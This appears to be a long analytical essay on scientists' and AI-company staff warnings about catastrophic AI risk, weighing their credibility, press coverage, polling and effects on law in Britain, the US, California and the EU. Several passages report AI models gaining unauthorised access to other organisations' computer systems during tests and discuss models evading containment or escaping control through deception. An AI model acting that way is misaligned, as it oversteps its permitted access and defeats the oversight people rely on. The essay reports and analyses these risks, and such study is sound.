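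He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. He wanted these standards to be mandatory and enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and he asked governments to make coordination a top priority.

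Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

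Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton called a 10% risk "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk.

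In a letter on 18 September, more than 100 experts, including Hinton, called for independent evaluators inside every company that builds frontier models. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, reports that the evaluators would examine the models, any real-world harm, and how the companies train, release and oversee their systems. David Duvenaud, who once led a team at Anthropic that tested models' alignment, said companies should not be "grading their own homework" and wanted evaluators to have deep access and protection from retaliation. The letter was organised by a coalition of groups that test AI systems, which could gain work if companies agreed.

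Twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Stan reports that they wrote in a personal capacity and warned that AI might outpace society's ability to adapt, that people might lose control of it, and that checks on power might weaken. They asked policymakers, including heads of government, to understand the possibility of an intelligence explosion and prepare for it.

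In the summer of 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries responded with another open letter. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they wanted an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. Developers would initially isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The signers thought voluntary commitments were not enough, so they asked companies to adopt strict standards immediately while governments worked on formal rules. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) adds that every containment failure would go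 into the registry and eventually become public.

The demands did not become steadily stricter. The prohibition demanded in 2025 was stricter than anything in the October 2026 letter, while the July letter asked only for the means to slow down later. Company employees were also less willing than outside campaigners to support an immediate ban. But officials could do much more with the requests of late 2026 than with the single-sentence statement of 2023, because a legislature can fund a registry or give inspectors a right of access.

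### Whether the warnings are advertising

People who sell AI have an obvious reason to describe it as powerful. Meyer made this argument the day the extinction statement was released, writing that its lack of detail suited company leaders because it exaggerated the technology's power without limiting what they could do later.

Critics made a similar argument about Anthropic in June 2026. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that the company called for an option to pause just days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. A recent funding round had valued it at nearly $1 trillion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe Anthropic wanted to slow down, and said there was "zero chance" the industry would. He thought the company's figures on AI-written code showed a helpful tool rather than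 a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

The Future of Life Institute accepts that companies have an incentive to create hype, but says concern about AI extends well beyond them. It notes that Hinton and Bengio both thought superintelligence might arrive in as little as five years. Hinton had left Google before he signed the extinction statement, and Meyer writes that Hinton had avoided criticising companies while he worked there. Coxon's announcement is even harder to explain as advertising, since he called his employer irresponsible as he left.

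If a speaker has an interest in selling AI or in raising money to study its risks, that is a reason to check their warning, but it does not refute it. It may be more useful to ask whether a company would bear any burden if officials acted on its warning. Compulsory audits would impose costs and could delay products. The July letter asked for tools that might one day have the same effects, but it required nothing of the signers' employers in the meantime, so it is consistent with both sincere concern and a desire for good publicity.

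### Whether they distract from present harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. The linguist Emily Bender responded to the 2023 statement by urging people to worry about "the real harms" that companies and the people in them were doing, rather than Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was more worried about a risk the statement did not mention, that AI would slowly damage society as he thought social media had.

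The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the statement despite the risk that it would take attention from climate change. He said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped that people might deal with one such problem in time. Many signers of the pause letter also worried about the harms that critics accused them of neglecting. Experiments have since tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Even if it doesn't, legislators have limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on discrimination.

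The two kinds of concern had moved closer together by October 2026. The 400 scientists wanted rules to address the kinds of incidents that had already happened, and their containment standards might also reduce the chance of a worse loss of control. A registry would help less with biased hiring software or lost jobs, so the objection still has some merit.

### The charge of technopanic

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that much of the alarm about AI follows the familiar pattern of a "technopanic", an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They say journalists made this one worse by competing for the most dramatic story, and cite a June 2023 *Time* cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They fear that such language will lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that prevent useful inventions.

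They list several signs of a technopanic, such as religious language about godlike machines or the end times, repeated references to films like *The Matrix*, calls for sweeping controls or surveillance of research, and no discussion of the downsides. One of their main examples is a 2023 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said governments should shut down all large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Another is the journalist Michael Cuenco's call for an indefinite ban on AI and a "deep freeze" of the AI revolution.

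Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that the label does not make the technology harmless, and that many critics of AI argue reasonably. Their list is a fair guide to careless writing but a poor test of whether a danger exists, since someone who had correctly identified a grave danger might also call for sweeping controls. Their complaint about costs is stronger, because a reader cannot judge a proposal that leaves them out. The pause letter and the extinction statement did not estimate the costs of restraint.

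The charge fits some warnings much better than others. The July letter opened by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, and it proposed no controls on research for now. The October letter asked for containment and reporting, both fairly ordinary measures for dangerous work. The demand to prohibit superintelligence fits the charge better, because enforcing a ban would probably require surveillance of chips and researchers, though the draft treaty that followed did discuss the downsides.

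### People who warn and keep building

Company leaders who warn about AI also face the question of why they don't stop building it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their answer that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing. But each would do best if it raced while the other slowed, and worst if it slowed while the other raced. Each therefore gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though they would rather both slow down. An agreement could help, but only if each company could check that the other was keeping to it, which is why the July signers asked for tools to do this.

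Pachocki gives two further reasons. The first is that OpenAI decided in about 2017 that it could influence the effects of advanced AI only by staying at the frontier of research. The second, which he considers the best argument for quickly training much smarter models, is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems. He warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Coxon had heard such arguments inside a leading company and still thought its conduct irresponsible. Hubinger stayed, although he saw the same danger.

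The dilemma explains why a company might keep building better than it explains why one would oppose rules for everyone. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Although a company could reply that a state law does not bind its foreign rivals, an audit is much milder than a slowdown and would provide some of the outside checking that Pachocki himself called for.

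OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after one of the summer's incidents, so a company can slow down alone, at least for a while. It also told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause alone.

### Engineering failures or signs of something worse

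Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not sign the October letter. According to Reuters, he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. If he is right, developers can prevent more of them with better engineering, and the incidents provide little evidence about superintelligence.

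His explanation is compatible with most of what the 400 scientists asked for. Containment standards and a registry are normal responses to engineering failures, and aviation has long relied on safety standards and incident reports. The real disagreement is about whether engineers can improve containment as fast as models get better at evading it. Pachocki doubts that they can at the present pace, since he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress.

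### What makes a warning credible

A warning deserves more weight if the speaker loses something by making it, if the speaker knows the subject, if people with different interests agree with it, and if others can check its claims. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Warning | Cost to the speakers | Relevant expertise | Breadth of agreement | Claim others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Mostly low | Mixed | Many signers, loose agreement | Partly |
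| Extinction statement, 2023 | Mostly low | High | Rival companies and academics | Hardly |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Mostly low | High | Rival companies | Partly |
| Coxon, September 2026 | High | High | One person, with some support | Partly |
| Cambridge paper, September 2026 | Mostly low | High | Rival companies and academics | Partly |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Mostly low | High | 34 countries | Mostly |

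Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people can be mistaken. Someone with the expertise to train models knows what they can do, but may know little about how governments or armies would respond.

Agreement is less broad than the number of letters suggests. Hinton and Bengio signed many of them, and Pachocki and Clark signed the July letter and also helped write the Cambridge paper, so the letters and the paper are not independent opinions. Christiano's change of mind is more informative than another signature from someone who was already worried. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

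Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is almost impossible to check, since nobody can repeat the next ten years and count the outcomes. The July letter is easier to examine. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) separate its claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research from its claim that this would be dangerous. They conclude in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation. That progress does not by itself show that full automation would be dangerous.

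The Cambridge paper gives its critics a number to dispute. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, explains that it depends on *r*, the return on research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research ability to bring the next one sooner. In a simple model where research effort grows in step with AI's ability, the time each doubling of ability takes, compared with the one before, is

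$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

The paper cites central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. In the simple model, each doubling would then take between 11% and 28% less time than the last. If *r* were 0.8, each would take 19% longer, and progress would slow. In the paper's calculations, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated and returns were similar.

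Researchers can test the estimates of *r* against new data, but the figures come from a time when people did most of the research. CSET warns that new data may not settle such disputes, because experts make different assumptions about how AI research works.

The October letter's warning is the easiest to check. Riehl reports that its signers expect incidents to become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure unless AI development changes immediately. A complete public registry of incidents would show whether they were becoming more frequent or more serious, and LeCun and the signers could then argue from the same evidence.

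## How the press and the public respond to the warnings

Most people who hear about a scientists' letter hear about it from the news. A warning can therefore reach politicians through their voters only if journalists report it and readers care enough to act.

### How journalists cover AI risk

News articles about AI referred to danger more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measured this by looking for words that call up a typical situation. The word "warn", for example, implies a speaker, a topic and a message. The share of articles with at least one situation linked to danger rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Warnings became much more common, and almost 82% of them involved AI in some way. In 18%, AI was part of the description of the speaker, presumably in phrases such as "AI experts". These figures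 don't isolate the effect of open letters, since ChatGPT itself also drew coverage.

Most news stories about AI's dangers are about risks other than extinction. Researchers who sorted coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk found that societal risks received the most coverage and existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasized different risks.

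Journalists have a reputation for exaggerating what AI can do. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, rated their work about two out of ten, and the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* finds some research support for this view. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a study of *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023 found more tension and doubt than that reputation suggests. The three papers often treated AI as inevitable, which makes a ban look pointless, but left open where it would lead, so their coverage still leaves room for warnings.

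Companies are prominent in some of the coverage. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) describes research on six mainstream British outlets in which industry led the debate, ahead of academic studies and political speeches. In Swedish newspapers, outside contributors write the debate articles. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) counted 74 of these articles, and academics were the largest group of contributors, with 31. Most articles on long-term risk came from people in mathematics, economics or philosophy, and all four by mathematicians had the same author. A few determined academics can apparently supply much of a country's public debate about extinction, although the sample is small and covers only one country.

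Attention to any one letter seems to be brief. After the extinction statement of May 2023, a CNN commentary complained that newsrooms had treated it as "just another headline" and that some large ones had left it off their home pages. The commentary gave an impression rather than a count, but search data also suggest limited public interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search services usually report interest relative to its peak, so "near zero" may mean only that the later peak was much higher. Even so, far more people searched for information on regulation after news about individual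 deaths than after the letters.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Critics of the 2023 statement feared that it would distract people from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

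Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

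Participants in the first and third experiments rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Those in the second and third rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some effects would look statistically significant by chance. An asterisk marks the effects that remained significant after correcting for this.

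| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a significant impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. The best evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms is a 0.42-point drop in that concern in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

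Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments cannot show what months of coverage would do. Participants could also rate every danger highly, because raising one rating did not require lowering another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

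### Which risks people say would make them act

Because people can become more worried about extinction without doing anything about it, Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Over 15 questions, a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

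Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and extinction. Extinction came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Much of the low score for mental health came from a single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can change the ranking.

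Because this method compares messages, it can't show whether the extinction messages would have moved anyone on their own. Respondents also only said what would move them, and didn't have to sign or write anything. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

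Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public and create political demand for AI rules. This doesn't obviously bias them towards their result, because they believe the danger of extinction is real and say that early warnings about it moved them to act. But they already expected the extinction theme to fail. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. The test ranked the messages but didn't test these explanations. It also predates the warnings of 2026 and that year's incidents with AI models, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

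### Polls before and after the 2026 warnings

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race". Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, after the extinction statement, the figure was 43%. By late 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The two best-known letters of 2023 did not start a lasting rise in concern. They may still have had some effect, since concern might have fallen faster without them. This series also has no figure from before the pause letter, so it can't rule out an initial rise.

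Concern had risen by September 2026, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump had dismissed warnings about extinction, which may help explain the split. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap later that month, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

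Several other organisations ran polls in the weeks after Coxon left Anthropic and company leaders called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one by Public First for *Politico*. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table also includes an earlier poll from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

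| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Public First for *Politico* | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate, including 37% who said significant or almost certain |
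| 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| 8 October 2026 | Associated Press and NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% said too fast |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this issue and published its survey results in the same month as its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The survey, conducted by the firm Bryson Gillette, gave respondents a description of superhuman AI before asking about it, so they may have been more worried than the public at large. News reports can add further slant. The title of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the *Politico* poll it covers, in which 26% called the risk only moderate and 22% thought it very small or non-existent.

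Support for a pause depends heavily on which answers a poll offers. Public First found that 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. A 2023 poll found 69% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but its question mentioned that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one.

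It is hard to tell how much of the concern came from the warnings, because during the same months people also read about AI models entering other organisations' computers and about data centres in their own states. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026, but the answers had hardly changed since March 2026, so most of the increase came before that year's main warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that March, had already reported that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. The question about daily life could miss a growing fear of extinction.

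YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after a week of warnings. The warnings could have caused the rise, but so could the events that prompted them.

### Agreement is not the same as priority

People often agree that AI might end humanity without treating it as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all those polled put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction was likely and still left AI off their list.

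Some of the agreement may be shallow. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Android Central covered an October 2025 poll as evidence that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity one day, but 61% of respondents also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Many respondents had probably not thought much about how the two answers fit together, though they are consistent, because a system less intelligent than people could still be very dangerous.

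Polls that ask about one goal at a time also make every goal look important. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. A politician with time for only one AI bill would learn little from these answers about which to choose. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that asked about AI alongside other problems. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

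The priority people give AI could still change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. The jump in searches after the suicides linked to chatbots fits this comparison. If he is right, early warnings may do little to move voters until something happens, but they could affect which explanations and remedies people have heard of by then.

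By 30 October 2026, more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). This opposition matters less to a candidate if the same voters base their vote on wages or health care.

### Trust in the people who warn

Scientists who ask for a particular policy may worry that the public will stop seeing them as impartial. Polls on AI show that trust depends on who is speaking. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, researchers at universities and non-profits were among the sources people said they would trust most for guidance on AI safety, as were international bodies. People trusted companies and their leaders much less. In a Quinnipiac poll a year later, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

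People can distrust company leaders, and not want them to write the rules for AI, while still believing that their fears are sincere. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

These polls compare types of speaker, so they don't show whether a university researcher loses trust by moving from describing a danger to demanding a ban. An experiment could test this by showing some readers a scientist's account of the risk and others the same account with a policy demand added. The result might depend on the demand, because a registry of incidents would burden the public much less than a prohibition. It might also depend on the reader's politics, now that liberals and conservatives disagree more about the danger.

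Evidence from other sciences would apply only partly to AI. Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, so their audience has to judge a commercial interest as well as a political opinion. The experience of climate scientists or doctors is a closer guide for an academic such as Bengio than for Pachocki, whose employer sells the technology he warns about.

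## What the warnings changed in law and government

Governments have taken many steps on AI since scientists began warning about it, but they were also responding to new products, elections, hacking incidents and lobbyists. To separate these influences, it helps to ask whether officials cited the warning, whether they adopted what it specifically asked for, and whether something else would explain their decision just as well.

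No single piece of evidence is enough to show that a warning changed policy. A politician, for example, can quote a famous scientist to justify a decision the cabinet made months earlier. The evidence is strongest when officials name the warning, adopt an unusual demand from it, and had no such plan before.

Government responses also differ in how much they can require of companies. A declaration or voluntary promise requires little of anyone, and an institute has staff and money but often no legal powers. Only a law with penalties can compel a reluctant company to comply.

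### The pause that did not happen

The main demand of the March 2023 pause letter was that AI laboratories stop training larger models for six months. No leading laboratory did so, and no government tried to make one stop. Musk, the letter's best-known signer, announced a new AI company of his own that July.

Six months after the letter calling for a pause, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* argued that the letter's organisers had failed to get one but might be succeeding over the longer term, because they had made it normal to express deep fears about AI. Axios pointed to worried voters, safety promises the White House had obtained from companies, and regulators from Europe to China who were hurrying to finish their rules.

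This evidence is mixed. YouGov found slightly less concern about human extinction that November than in April. China had its own reasons to regulate chatbots, including controlling what they say about politics. The American promises overlapped with some of the letter's lesser demands, such as outside testing and labels for AI-generated content, but they were voluntary. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, told Axios they were "not nearly up to the task".

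Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had hurt its authors' credibility with developers. Any damage was limited, since the heads of several leading laboratories signed the extinction statement two months later.

### Britain's summit and institute

Britain provides the best evidence from 2023 that a warning mattered. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and announced that Britain would set up an AI safety institute. A week later he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The extinction statement had called only for making the risk a global priority, and a summit of governments comes close to that.

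But the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in mid-March, before either warning, largely to help Britain build and use AI. Ministers gave it £100 million in April. In June they put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently called for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI". The warnings therefore probably influenced the taskforce's work more than its creation. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI, and a summit would have served that purpose even if no one had published a letter.

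Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that one summit could not change the world but could "create an institutional framework". The summit largely created one, with the United States announcing its own institute and the attending governments asking Bengio to lead what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Aguirre had hoped for more, and called the British process the best bet for "slowing down" AI, but interest in safety faded. The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit", and Britain and the United States declined to sign its final declaration. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, but kept its staff and most of its work on dangerous abilities.

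### An American order and its repeal

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. The pause letter had called for closely similar government tracking of powerful models and large pools of computing power. The order also covered models that might escape human control through deception, a danger that few laws had mentioned before.

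Other causes explain the order at least as well as the warnings do. The White House had published a "blueprint" for people's rights in relation to AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT then made AI hard for politicians to ignore. The Associated Press reported that Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which his deputy chief of staff said gave him more to worry about. The scientists' warnings may have influenced what the order covered, but Biden would probably have signed some order without them.

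President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The election explains the reversal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's policies as "overreaching and harmful". It also lists a December 2025 order meant to protect companies from differing state laws.

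The change of president ended a duty on companies, but some of the government's testing work survived. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises a plan that Trump released in July 2025. He removed regulations but kept evaluations of AI models, national security assessments and measures against biological threats. The American institute also continued, under the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testing may have survived because officials who wanted to win a race with China also wanted to know what AI could do.

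### How 25 experts judged the response

On 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul, 25 experts published an assessment of what governments had done. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the first rules important initial steps but concluded that existing plans "fall critically short in view of the rapid progress". The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* illustrates the shortfall by comparing the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

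The paper in *Science* is a useful test of influence because it made specific requests. Bengio and colleagues argued that tests can show a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore wanted developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aircraft makers already do this. Officials would set the acceptable level of risk, check the argument with outside experts and hold developers liable if it proved false. The table roughly summarizes what had happened to the main requests by early December 2026.

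| Request in the 2024 paper | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expert institutions with far more money | Substantial in Britain, modest in the United States |
| Whistleblower protection and incident reports | Law in California, partly law in the EU, no general US law |
| Outside auditors with deep access from the start of development | Six companies have promised auditors, without stating their access |
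| Safety cases that developers must prove | Something similar in the EU's voluntary code |
| Power to license or halt development | No licences, though the EU can order a model off its market |
| Rules that tighten when AI reaches a capability milestone | Mostly company promises |

The companies acted first on the last request. At Seoul, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous abilities. The paper had recommended such if-then commitments, but it came out only a day earlier, so it can't have prompted the promise by itself. An earlier version had circulated since October 2023, but Anthropic had published its own framework that September, and the scientists and the companies were drawing on the same ideas.

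### Two Californian bills

California comes closest to an experiment, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, put two bills on advanced AI before the same governor a year apart. The first, SB 1047, had an unusually direct link to the people who gave the warnings. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its sister organisation helped sponsor the bill. Hinton and Bengio also publicly supported it.

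California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to submit to yearly outside audits and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state could have sued them for serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of the state's members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

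Newsom then asked for a report on AI policy. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three experts who led it, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener amended his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report closely. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and they can face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

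SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Scientists had campaigned for a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. SB 53 passed after a panel that included a critic of SB 1047 recommended its main measures. This is better evidence for the influence of expert advice than for that of public alarm, though Newsom would have had less reason to ask for advice without SB 1047.

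### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act almost two years before the pause letter, so the letter and later warnings cannot have caused the law itself, though they may have affected its rules for general-purpose models. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the Act publicly answered the pause letter. They rejected its more alarmist passages but shared some of its concerns, promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI, and called for a global summit. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to Parliament.

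The release of ChatGPT explains the timing as well as the warnings do, and national governments had been discussing provisions on general-purpose AI since 2021. The scientists' influence is easier to trace in the details. Bengio helped lead the experts who wrote the code of practice for complying with the rules, which includes loss of control among the risks developers must assess. Companies don't have to sign the code, but the duties it is meant to help them meet are binding.

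Companies have also campaigned by open letter. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year pause on parts of the EU's AI Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, by up to 16 months. As with the scientists' letters, we have to ask whether the policy would have changed anyway. The firms' letter may have added little, because the Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

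In October 2026, 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee models capable of cyberattacks. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), an article in The News International. She had a point, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and protect their systems. But it mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that summer's incidents happened during tests. The Act also doesn't create the public, worldwide registry the scientists wanted. Virkkunen's reply suggests that an existing law can make officials less willing to consider a new warning.

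### Words at the United Nations

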